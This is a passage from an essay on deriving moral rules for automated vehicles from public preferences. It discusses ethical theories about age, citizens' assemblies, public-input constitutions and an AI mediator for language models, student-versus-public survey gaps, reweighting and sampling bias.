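But these two votes are not independent. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people's choices behind a veil of ignorance closely resembled utilitarian ones. The count also depends on who chose the theories. John Harris, the philosopher who dismissed the Moral Machine, defends a "fair innings" view on which everyone below a threshold age, originally about 70, has an equal claim to be saved. On this view, the two ventilator patients have equal claims. The Dutch students' weights don't fit it, although the attribute is called "fair innings", because they penalise harm to somebody aged 50 to 70 much less than harm to a child.

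The theories also disagree about which young people to favour. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years, utilitarians have no reason to prefer either. Savulescu reports that the public strongly favours the younger one, and suggests that she may deserve more because she has had less life. Ronald Dworkin held that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's because it frustrates plans and investments that the infant has not yet made. Moral Machine participants, however, favoured the baby above every other character.

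Savulescu and colleagues tentatively suggest that only large differences in age should count. A car might spare a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Their evidence comes from a study in which people chose between infants with different life expectancies, so it concerns years left to live rather than age itself. They have no ready method for cases where some theories support a popular judgment and others reject it. A rule that favoured the young would have some legitimacy but only a qualified moral justification.

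The procedure works better for gender. Gender is not a reason to spare someone under any of the three theories, so the procedure excludes the public's preference for sparing women. Social status might be harder to handle, because a utilitarian could argue that some people contribute more to others' well-being.

### Choosing citizens by lottery

The public part of this deliberation could take place in a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to study and discuss an issue. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) note in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies to make key national policy decisions.

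Organisers typically invite a large random sample of people, then hold a second lottery among those who accept. They stratify this second lottery, which means they fill a set number of seats from each age group, region and so on. Suppose half of a country's adults have a degree. The organisers invite 5,000 graduates and 5,000 non-graduates, and 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates accept. To fill 100 seats, they draw 50 people from each group. A graduate who accepted therefore has a one in six chance of getting a seat, compared with one in two for a non-graduate who accepted.

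The assembly now matches the country on education. But only 2% of the invited non-graduates accepted, and they may have more free time or stronger opinions than those who declined. Stratification corrects only for characteristics that the organisers recorded. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that people with more time or knowledge of the process can be over-represented and dominate the discussion. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying members and providing childcare, but they cannot make people attend.

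Even so, this differs considerably from the samples behind most automated ethical decisions. A lorry driver who never visited a Dutch campus had almost no chance of joining the choice experiment there. Anyone could visit the Moral Machine, but its participants were self-selected. Besides answering questions, assembly members usually hear evidence, question experts and discuss the issue over several sessions.

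Deliberation takes time. The same essay describes a 20-year process in which public consultations in the United States changed the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The old system took account of waiting time and expected years of life, and critics asked whether it discriminated against the elderly. After many rounds of feedback, the new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

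### Public input to language models

AI developers have tried faster methods, mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles for choosing between possible answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to write one based on public input. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, although only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

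Participants voted on short statements, for example that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and 275 remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

Software then divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85% of each group support. A statement that 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support scores 0.49, so it is excluded even though a clear majority supports it. The researchers chose the cut-off for its practical effect rather than on moral grounds, since it gave the public's constitution 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

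*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because either group can block a statement that the other likes. But a minority of 10% spread across both groups cannot block anything, even a principle that affects its members most.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. But its answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans, whatever their politics, probably because it declined to take sides more often. People may want a machine to stay neutral even on questions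 where they have opinions, so this need not be a failure.

It is less clear how closely the model followed its principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although those conflicts are the hardest part of programming a car.

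OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise on the Model Spec, the company's document setting out how its models should behave. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

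OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, then adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. They may have been right to do so, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

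Neither exercise involved much deliberation. Participants answered individually and did not discuss the issues with experts or one another. The developers also had the final say, whereas in collective reflective equilibrium the final say belongs to policymakers, whom voters can remove.

### A language model as mediator

Tessler and colleagues used a language model to help people deliberate. They named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One part of the system drafts many possible group statements. Another part predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election selects the most promising statements. Participants then rank the selected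 statements themselves, criticise the winner in writing, and rank a revised set.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had received training and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professionals.

The findings on minority views are more mixed. The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to a statement by locating the text on a scale between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, written after participants had criticised the first. But outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority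 view. Participants' positions moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The system may also represent some people better than others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would miscount their votes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Participants who exchange text through a machine miss some of that, such as when they read a fair summary of cyclists' concerns instead of talking to a cyclist who was hit by a car.

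### How far opinions move

In the main experiments, participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30%. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered.

Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation, had recruited by stratified lottery. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without expert witnesses. Support for five proposals rose:

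| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was weaker for the last three. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not significant. Views on Brexit did not change.

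On asylum and national pride, the minority view became the majority view, so a vote after deliberation would have reversed the result of a vote before it. But the result on asylum was close, and a simple random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The assembly is therefore better evidence that deliberation changes people's minds than of which side the country would take after deliberating.

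Moral judgments about individual patients can also change. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. The participants were talking to a researcher, not to people who disagreed with them, so having to explain themselves may have been enough to change their minds.

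None of this shows that the new opinions were better. Tessler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that citizens' assemblies can bring opinions together or polarise them, and can lead to better or worse decisions. Participants in their study rated their positions immediately after deliberating, so it is also unclear how long the changes last.

### What deliberation cannot settle

If deliberation succeeds, members who have spent several weekends on crash dilemmas will no longer think quite like the public they came from. A rule that satisfies them may still anger everyone else, which is a problem if the aim is public acceptance. A defender can compare the assembly to a jury, whose verdict people accept although they did not hear the evidence. That seems reasonable, but it requires the public to trust the process, which is a greater demand than asking whether they like the rule.

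Organisers also influence the result by choosing the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts, and the Habermas Machine team vetted its questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. An assembly that must decide whether a car should spare a child or a pensioner may never consider treating them equally, but it probably would if asked what a car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone. An easy safeguard is to let members add options, as participants in Anthropic's exercise could add statements.

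Even well-run deliberation leaves some disagreement. Among the groups where unanimity rose to 38.6%, more than 60% were still divided after the mediation. Small groups can also agree internally but disagree with each other, since half might unanimously want age to count and the other half unanimously reject it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A written statement can record that most members would spare the child and some think age is irrelevant, whereas a goal function has to give age a particular weight, and a weight of zero sides with those who think it irrelevant.

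## How far students' answers match the public's

Researchers often use students to study what people in general think, and others have criticised this for decades. In 1986 the psychologist David Sears criticised social psychology's "narrow data base" in *College sophomores in the laboratory*. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan broadened the criticism in 2010 in *The weirdest people in the world?* Most participants in psychological research come from societies they labelled WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), although most people live elsewhere.

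Students may differ from other people in their own country, and their country may differ from the rest of the world. A representative sample of Dutch adults would solve the first problem but not the second, because the Dutch public is also WEIRD. For a rule that governs Dutch roads, the first problem matters more. Several researchers have measured such gaps by putting the same questions to students and to a broader sample in the same place, mostly using attitude questions and games played for money.

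### Attitudes in 59 countries

Hanel and Vione (2016) made the widest comparison in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* They used the answers that 6,352 students and 78,385 other people in 59 countries gave to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. The students' average age was 22 and the others' was 43.

Three of the 12 scales they compared concerned morality. On these, people rated from 1 to 10 how justifiable they found personal and sexual matters (such as abortion and homosexuality), dishonest acts (such as stealing or taking a bribe) and domestic violence. The other scales covered five personality traits, trust in strangers, perceived respect for the elderly, and two political topics.

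Hanel and Vione expressed each gap as a Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Averaged over all countries, students were slightly more permissive on each moral scale, by 0.21 on personal and sexual matters, 0.18 on dishonesty and 0.06 on domestic violence. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.21 means that a randomly chosen student is more permissive than a randomly chosen non-student about 56% of the time.

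The gaps in individual countries were often larger. Most lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and a few reached 0.8. On every scale, students scored higher than the public in some countries and lower in others. Part of this variation is noise, since with roughly 100 students per country, chance could easily move a gap by 0.2 in either direction. But statistical tests showed that, on all 12 scales, the gap varied between countries by more than chance would explain.

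Researchers could correct for a predictable gap, for example by subtracting 0.2 if students were 0.2 more permissive everywhere. Hanel and Vione therefore looked for something that would predict the gap. They expected it to be larger in cultures that prize independence, where students face less pressure to think as their elders do, but found this pattern only for dishonesty. Age did not reliably predict the gap either. Younger people usually score lower on conscientiousness, but students in Colombia and Pakistan scored higher than the public.

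An unpredictable gap between students and the public is especially a problem when researchers compare countries. Chinese students were much more open to new experiences than Pakistani students, with a gap of 1.38, while the two general publics differed by only 0.15. The survey measured openness with just two questions, so the exact figures are imprecise. Even so, if other countries repeat the Dutch choice experiment, as Gros and colleagues suggest, and each team recruits on the nearest campus, the weights may differ between countries whose publics agree.

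Hanel and Vione conclude that researchers cannot generalise from students to the public, but their figures show more similarity between the two groups than that conclusion suggests. They calculated 537 Bayes factors, each of which shows how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The evidence at least moderately favoured no difference in 322 of the comparisons (60%), and it favoured a difference in 175 (33%). Hanel and Vione stress that only 23 comparisons (4%) gave *strong* support for no difference, which required a factor of more than ten, but samples of this size could hardly reach that threshold. By a rough calculation with their settings, a country with the average number of students could reach a factor of only about nine, even if students and non-students had identical averages.

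Students often give roughly the same answer as the public, but nobody can predict where their answers will differ. A researcher with only a student sample can't tell whether her country and question belong to the 60% or the 33%.

Hanel and Vione also found that students varied among themselves about as much as other people did. This contradicts a large 2001 meta-analysis by Robert Peterson, which pooled earlier meta-analyses and found students more alike than non-students. According to Hanel and Vione, Peterson's non-student groups were often only one part of the public, such as housewives, so his result is a weaker guide to how students compare with the public as a whole.

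### Trust and generosity

People can tell an interviewer that bribery is wrong without giving anything up, so economists study social preferences, such as concern for fairness and for other people's gains, with games played for real money. In a dictator game, one person receives a sum and decides how much to give to a stranger. In a trust game, a sender passes money to a responder, the experimenter multiplies it, and the responder decides how much to return.

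In *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2011) ran the same trust game with 295 students at the University of Zurich and 1,001 people from a representative sample of the city's residents. Each player started with 20 Swiss francs, and the experimenters tripled whatever the sender passed on. Students and residents trusted strangers about equally, sending 13.47 and 13.17 francs on average. But students returned 15% less, about 16 francs compared with 19 from residents, averaged over all the amounts a sender could choose.

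The results from Norway are less favourable to student samples. Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues (2011), in *Social Preferences in the Lab*, brought 239 students and 136 other adults into the laboratory. Half of the students came from a business school in Bergen, and the rest studied subjects other than economics in Oslo. The other adults lived near the business school, in an area whose residents match the Norwegian population on age, gender, employment and income.

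| Average share of the money | Students | Representative group |
|---|---|---|
| Given away in the dictator game, men | 22.6% | 40.3% |
| Given away in the dictator game, women | 32.2% | 41.7% |
| Sent in the trust game, everyone | 54.1% | 51.7% |
| Returned in the trust game, men | 19.7% | 36.5% |
| Returned in the trust game, women | 22.5% | 25.9% |

Students and the representative group again showed similar trust but differed in generosity. Overall, the representative group gave away 52% more than the students in the dictator game and returned 43% more in the trust game. In the dictator game, students most often kept everything, while the representative group most often shared equally. The Oslo students were closer to the public than the business students, but they still gave less.

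Some of this gap may arise because students tend to have little money, so giving away 100 kroner is a bigger sacrifice for them. The researchers also paid the representative group 300 kroner for taking part, to compensate for extra travel, and the students 100. People who have just received more may feel freer to give. Neither explanation would apply to a question about whom a car should hit, because answering it doesn't involve giving away money.

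The Norwegian samples also differed in the gap between men and women, and this result is harder to dismiss. Among students, women gave away about ten percentage points more than men. In the representative group, the difference was less than two points and not statistically significant. A researcher who studied only students would have wrongly reported that Norwegian women are more generous than Norwegian men in this game.

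Cappelen and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave each moral motive in the trust game, including efficiency, which means making the total amount of money as large as possible. Male and female students gave the motives the same relative importance. In the representative group, men cared more about efficiency than students did, while women gave it no importance. If efficiency with money resembles reducing total harm on the road, a single weight taken from students would fit neither the men nor the women in the general public. The comparison is loose, but the finding concerns the relative weights of moral considerations, which a goal function has to contain.

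### Are student volunteers unusual students?

Students who respond to a campus poster may be unusually helpful or unusually keen on the payment. Hanel and Vione's comparison cannot show how much this matters, because it used students from the World Values Survey, who were not recruited by poster.

Falk and colleagues compared the donations of students who had taken part in economics experiments with those of students who had not. Every semester, each student at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to give 5 francs to a fund for foreign students and 7 francs to a fund for students in need. The decisions involved real money, and students did not know that anyone would study them. The researchers matched the decisions of 16,666 students to the records of the university's economics laboratory, where 1,783 of them had taken part in at least one experiment.

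Three-quarters of both participants and non-participants had given to at least one fund when they first enrolled. The average gift was 8.45 francs among participants and 8.39 among non-participants. Law and medical students volunteered more often than arts students, but this hardly affected the two groups' generosity. With so many students in the data, a substantial difference in giving would have shown up. This is good evidence that volunteering for an experiment, at least, does not distort measures of generosity within a student body.

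Exadaktylos, Espín and Brañas-Garza (2013), in *Experimental subjects are not different*, used a representative sample of 765 people from one city to separate the effect of being a student from the effect of volunteering for experiments. *Heterogeneous Motives in the Trust Game*, which appears to use the same survey, describes the fieldwork in Granada. Pairs of interviewers visited people at home, so the sample included people who would never have come to a laboratory. Each participant made five decisions across a dictator game, a trust game and an ultimatum game (in which the responder can reject an unfair offer, leaving both players with nothing). One in ten participants was paid.

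The title states the conclusion, a strong defence of student samples. However, Exadaktylos (2013), in *Economic Experiments Outside the Lab*, adds a qualification: the behaviour of student volunteers was "not that much different" from that of other groups once the analysis controlled for basic demographic characteristics. Similarly, when Falk and colleagues controlled for age, marriage, education, politics and a few other characteristics in their Zurich study, the gap in the amounts returned almost vanished, although the estimate became much less precise.

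Controls of this kind show whether students behave like other people *of the same age and background*. That is useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether being a student changes how people treat one another. It is less useful to a regulator, because the public is older than the student body and more often married. If married people return more money, a student sample underestimates what the public returns, even if a regression can explain the difference. Falk and colleagues treat the uncontrolled comparison as the most relevant for judging the two groups of participants.

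### Levels and relationships

The Zurich experiment also shows why defenders and critics of student samples can both be right. Students returned less money than residents did, but the amount they returned rose with the sender's trust at almost the same rate. For each extra franc the sender passed on, students returned about 1.54 francs more and residents about 1.60.

*Testing a policy intervention in the lab* describes other research with this pattern. In one experiment on distributive justice, an intervention had a similar effect on students and non-students. Another study found that standard participant pools behaved significantly differently from the broader population, although the direction in which behaviour changed from one game to the next was very stable. Experimental scientists usually care most about whether one thing affects another. Economists used the trust game partly to show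 that people repay kindness at all, and the Zurich students served well for that purpose. Falk and colleagues reasonably treat student results as a lower bound on how generous people are.

Designers of a machine that has to act need to know how many people favour each choice, as well as how that share changes with the circumstances. In an invented example, a car must kill either one pedestrian or all its passengers. Each extra passenger doubles the odds that someone will choose to sacrifice the pedestrian, among both students and the public. The two groups differ only in the odds they start from.

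| Passengers at risk | Students who would sacrifice the pedestrian | Members of the public who would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 44% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |

A psychologist could study either students or the public and correctly report how the number of passengers affects people's choices. But if the car has three passengers, following the majority of students would mean killing the pedestrian, while following the majority of the public would mean killing the passengers. A lower bound would not help the designers either, because they need to know the number of passengers at which the majority's choice changes.

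Cappelen and colleagues cite the economist Simon Gächter, who argues that students are an excellent starting point for research because they quickly understand abstract tasks. This matters for the long and demanding Dutch choice experiment, because tired or confused participants answer erratically, which shrinks the estimated weights. If researchers ran the same experiment with the public and got smaller weights, they would have to check whether people cared less about the attributes or found the task harder.

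### Vehicle dilemmas in the United States and Denmark

Money games are quite different from deciding whom a car should hit. The closest thing to a comparison on vehicles is *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), which Mayer and colleagues describe, because it used both a general online sample and a young laboratory sample. Six of its studies were online, with about 3,400 participants in the United States and average ages ranging from 32 to 38. The seventh took place in a Danish laboratory with 128 people, who were 25 on average. In every study, an automated car had to kill either its passengers or one or more pedestrians.

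Frank and colleagues report odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a change in the situation doubles the odds that a participant will sacrifice the pedestrian, and 0.5 means that it halves them.

| Change in the situation | US online studies | Danish laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Answering under time pressure | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Answering as the passenger instead of the pedestrian | 1.64 | 2.87 |
| Two passengers instead of one | 1.93 | 2.24 |
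| A child among the passengers | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.50 |
| Pedestrian crossing at a red light | 0.61 | 3.63 |

The first three effects were in the same direction in both countries. People who had to answer quickly were more protective of pedestrians, people tended to favour the role they were imagining, and a second passenger made them more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian.

The apparent sharp disagreement over the red light probably comes from how the scene was drawn. In the online version, participants could have thought the light was meant for the car, which would make the car the lawbreaker. Frank and colleagues redrew the picture for the laboratory, and the effect reversed. The different results for the child may also come from the studies' designs. Each online participant judged one dilemma, so nobody saw the same crash with and without a child. The Danish participants judged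 84, and they may have paid more attention to the child because it appeared in some dilemmas but not others.

These studies do not directly test students against the public. The two samples differed in country, setting and number of dilemmas, so a difference in their answers could come from any of these. The Danish participants came from a laboratory's volunteer pool, and many may have been students, but Frank and colleagues do not identify them as students. They also left the Danish study out when they pooled their results, because its design was so different. The overall percentages are even harder to compare than the effects. Danish observers with time to think sacrificed the pedestrians in half of the dilemmas, compared with 38% of American observers in the first study, but the Danish dilemmas often put two or four passengers at risk.

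A proper test would give the same dilemmas to students and to a representative sample in the same country, with the same pictures and time limit. The time limit alone can change the results. In the first American study, 36.5% of participants sacrificed the pedestrian when they had up to 30 seconds, but only 21.5% did when they had five seconds.

The data give little support to Frank and colleagues' further suggestion that representative samples of Americans have a bias of their own. Most Americans travel by car, so they may take the passenger's side even when researchers ask them to answer as observers. If so, the Dutch students, who rarely travel by car, might be a useful corrective. But how often people used a car made no significant difference in any of the online studies, and in Denmark frequent car users were slightly less willing to sacrifice pedestrians.

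### Age and generation

Age is the most obvious difference between students and everyone else, and it mattered in these dilemmas. In Denmark, each year of age multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 0.98. In the World Values Survey, students were 22 on average and non-students were 43. If half of a group of 22-year-olds would sacrifice the pedestrian, the model predicts that about 40% of 43-year-olds would.

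Older participants were also significantly more protective of pedestrians in five of the six online analyses, some of which share participants. Frank and colleagues label the odds ratios, 0.69 to 0.78, as effects per year of age. That is very unlikely, because a 20-year age difference would then reduce the odds almost to zero. If the ratios are instead per standard deviation of age, about 12 years, they amount to 0.97 or 0.98 per year, very close to the Danish figure.

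The Danish estimate is less certain than it looks because only 128 people made the 10,752 decisions behind it, and few of them can have been much over 30. It might still help explain why the preference for pedestrians over passengers was the only Moral Machine result that changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted their American sample. But that change may not be due to age, because the reweighting also corrected for gender, and women favored pedestrians more than men did in most of the online studies.

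These studies surveyed people of different ages at about the same time, so they cannot show whether people become more protective of pedestrians as they grow older (an age effect) or whether earlier generations were always more protective (a cohort effect). To separate the two, researchers would have to present the same dilemmas to people of the same age in different decades.

Whether moral preferences change with age or differ between generations matters for a machine that will be on the road for 20 years. If they change with age, today's students will come to agree with today's older adults, and a rule based on students' answers will always be out of step with the public. If they differ between generations, the public will come to resemble today's students as they replace older people, and the rule will fit better each year. That could be an argument for asking students about a future technology,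 but older people who cross the road today have as much right to be counted as people who will cross it in 2045.

### Which results carry over to a goal function

In the money games, students matched the public on trust in both Zurich and Norway, and in Zurich they also matched it on how strongly they responded to being trusted. They did not match it on how much they gave or returned. In Norway, students also differed from the public in the gap between men and women and in the relative importance of moral motives. Students' average moral attitudes were roughly the same as the public's in many countries but clearly different in others. For vehicle dilemmas, the American and Danish results make it plausible that the effects of the number of people at risk and of the participant's role hold across samples, but they don't show how large those effects would be among the public.

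Given this pattern, the directions of the Dutch weights are much more likely than their sizes to hold for the public. It would be surprising if the public preferred killing someone to injuring them, or harming a blameless person to harming a careless one. But the machine's decision can depend on the sizes of the weights even when everyone agrees on the directions.

Under the students' weights, a car would kill a pedestrian lawfully rather than injure one through a severe traffic violation, because the violation carries a penalty of 1.87 points and a death is only 1.15 points worse than an injury. Suppose the public agrees with the students about everything except the violation, which it puts at 1.10 points. Both groups then think that breaking traffic law is bad and that death is worse than injury, but the public's car would break the law and the pedestrian would survive. The public's weight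 for the violation in this example is about 41% smaller than the students'. The students in Norway gave away about 34% less than the representative group, so gaps of roughly this size do occur between students and other people, at least when money is at stake.

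## When an unrepresentative sample can support a general claim

A researcher who has asked only students may still be able to defend a claim about everyone if she can explain why the ways students differ from other people do not affect her result. This is much easier for some claims than for others.

### Why experiments can often use students

Druckman and Kam (2009) argue in *Students as Experimental Participants* that a student sample misleads researchers about an effect only when a trait changes the size of the effect and students have more or less of that trait than other people do. Even then, researchers can correct for the difference if they measure the trait and it varies enough among the students.

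Their example is an experiment on whether a persuasive message changes people's opinions about a policy. Researchers show the message to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two halves. If the message moves everyone by the same amount, the experiment will give the right answer on average with any group, however unrepresentative. But the message may have less effect on people whose opinions are already settled. Suppose a score Z runs from 0 (unsettled) to 1 (firmly settled), and the message shifts a person's opinion by 5 − 5Z points.

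Druckman and Kam simulated this experiment with three invented samples of 200 people. In the student sample, 90% scored 0 and 10% scored 1. Among delegates to a party convention, 10% scored 0 and 90% scored 1. Scores in a random sample of the public centred on 0.5. The average effect was 4.5 points among students, 0.5 among delegates and 2.5 in the random sample. A researcher who applied the students' figure to the public would overstate the effect by 80%.

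When Druckman and Kam instead estimated how the effect varied with Z, all three samples gave the right formula on average. The student sample had only 20 members with settled opinions, but it would have failed only if it had almost no such members. A researcher who knows that the public's average score is 0.5 could put that number into the formula and get an effect of 2.5 without showing the message to anyone outside the university.

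This works only if the researcher has thought of Z and measured it. Druckman and Kam reply that a random sample also misleads researchers who ignore Z, because a single average hides how the message works. But a government that plans to send the message to everyone wants the average, and a random sample provides it even if nobody has thought of Z.

Druckman and Kam also doubt that students are as unusual as critics suppose. In a 2006 survey of Americans, students and other adults had similar averages on party loyalty, ideology, views on homosexuality and the importance of religion. The two groups differed in how often they attended religious services, how much they knew about politics and where they got their news. Druckman and Kam conclude that critics should have to show that a student sample causes a problem.

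### Effects and preferences

An experiment like this one compares students with other students. If students are unusually left-wing, both groups are, so much of that bias cancels out. A survey of preferences has no comparison group, so whatever is unusual about students stays in the result. Druckman and Kam defend student samples only for estimating causal effects, and they note that their own sample would be inappropriate for estimating how settled the general population's opinions are.

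The weights from a discrete choice experiment on an unrepresentative sample may not hold for the wider population. They measure how changing an attribute changes people's choices, which depends on how much those people care about the attribute. In the Dutch campus study, for example, the weight for age is the effect of changing the age of the person harmed. The choice of participants would hardly matter for that weight if everyone cared about age equally, but otherwise the effect differs from person to person.

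So the researchers would have to model what makes people's weights differ, as Druckman and Kam did with Z. Gros and colleagues' model contains no information about the participants, but they suggest that future work could add demographic characteristics and moral outlook.

### Reweighting a student sample

Researchers who want to know what a population prefers can try reweighting, the correction that the Moral Machine's researchers applied to their American volunteers. It means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. In this invented example, students and the public answer a question about a proposed rule for automated vehicles:

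| | Share of students | Share of the public | Support among students | Support among non-students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 25% | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Not religious | 75% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

Overall, 70% of the students support the rule (25% × 40% + 75% × 80%). A researcher who knows that 60% of the public is religious can count each religious student 2.4 times and each nonreligious student about 0.53 times. Her estimate then falls to 56% (60% × 40% + 40% × 80%). The new estimate is less precise because a quarter of the students now carry 60% of the weight. With 100 students, the reweighted result is about as precise as an unweighted result from 60.

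However, the researcher cannot see the last column. Only 25% of religious non-students support the rule, so true public support is 47% (ignoring the small share of the public who are students). Reweighting brought the estimate closer to the true figure, but it still wrongly showed majority support.

Reweighting therefore works only if researchers measure the right characteristic and students resemble non-students who share it. Choosing the right measure can be difficult. In the American survey, students and other adults found religion equally important but differed in how often they attended services. A researcher who measured religion by its importance would have missed the difference in attendance and found nothing to correct.

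Every group must also be present in the sample. The Dutch choice experiment estimated how bad it is to harm somebody over 80, but about two of its participants were between 35 and 54, and nobody was older. Reweighting by age would make those two represent everyone in their age group, and it could not add the views of people over 54, because the sample has no answers from them. The researchers could assume that any trend among younger people continues into old age, but they could not test this with their data.

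### Chance error

Even a sample with no bias can mislead by chance. Gros and colleagues collected 2,088 choices across 30 scenarios, or about 70 per scenario. Suppose 60% of the people who saw one scenario chose option A. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 70) ≈ 0.115,

or between 11 and 12 percentage points either way. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%, so the researchers couldn't be confident that most people would choose A. About 1,000 answers would reduce the margin to three points.

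The choice model reduces this problem by pooling the answers to different scenarios, which gives it many more than 70 choices to estimate the weights from. But the margin of error covers only chance differences between random samples. It is valid only if the researchers drew participants at random from the group they want to describe, and participants in a campus study are at best a random sample of the students who would respond to a poster.

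### Why a huge sample may not help

More answers reduce chance error, so a researcher who can't get a random sample might hope to make up for it with a very large one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, shows why this often fails. The difference between a sample's average and the population's average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ measures how much opinions vary, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and holding the opinion in question. If supporters and opponents of a rule are equally likely to answer, ρ is close to zero. If supporters are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the survey overstates support.

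From this equation, Meng derives an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. It is approximately

f / (1 − f) ÷ ρ².

Suppose 500,000 people volunteer out of 250 million adults, and the correlation is 0.01. Then f is 0.002, and the effective sample size is about 0.002 ÷ 0.0001, or 20.

A correlation of 0.01 is larger than it sounds when so few people answer. If the public is evenly divided, the correlation here could be at most about 0.045, and only if every volunteer supported the rule. A value of 0.01 means that about 24 in every 10,000 supporters answer, compared with about 16 in every 10,000 opponents. A difference of that size is plausible between people who enjoy thinking about driverless cars and people who don't.

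The survey would then show 61% support for a rule that only half the public supports. With 500,000 answers, the usual margin of error is 0.14 points, so the researchers would be almost certain, wrongly, that a majority supports the rule. If only 50 people had volunteered, with the same difference in willingness, the expected result would still be 61%, but the margin would be about 14 points, wide enough to include the true figure of 50%. As Meng points out, collecting more data in this way makes researchers more confident in a wrong answer.

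A somewhat biased sample would be nearly right if it covered 99% of the population, but the improvement comes only very late as samples approach that size. According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, the 99% case makes it tempting to expect accuracy to rise steadily instead. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05 between whether people are in the sample and how they answer, a sample of half the population is worth at most 400 randomly chosen people.

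His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey of voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of roughly 400.

Meng could estimate this correlation because the election revealed the true result. The sample alone would not have been enough, since everyone in it answered. This is a serious problem for research on moral preferences, because no election will show how many people think a car should spare a child. The Moral Machine's researchers used official figures for age and income, but no such figures exist for moral opinions.

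At best, researchers can try several plausible correlations and check whether their conclusion holds for each. With 500,000 volunteers and a correlation of 0.01, a result of 61% could come from an evenly divided public. A result of 80% would still mean that about 70% of the public agreed. Volunteers' answers can therefore be good evidence of a large majority, as long as researchers have some reason to think that the correlation is not much above 0.01.

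### The vaccine surveys

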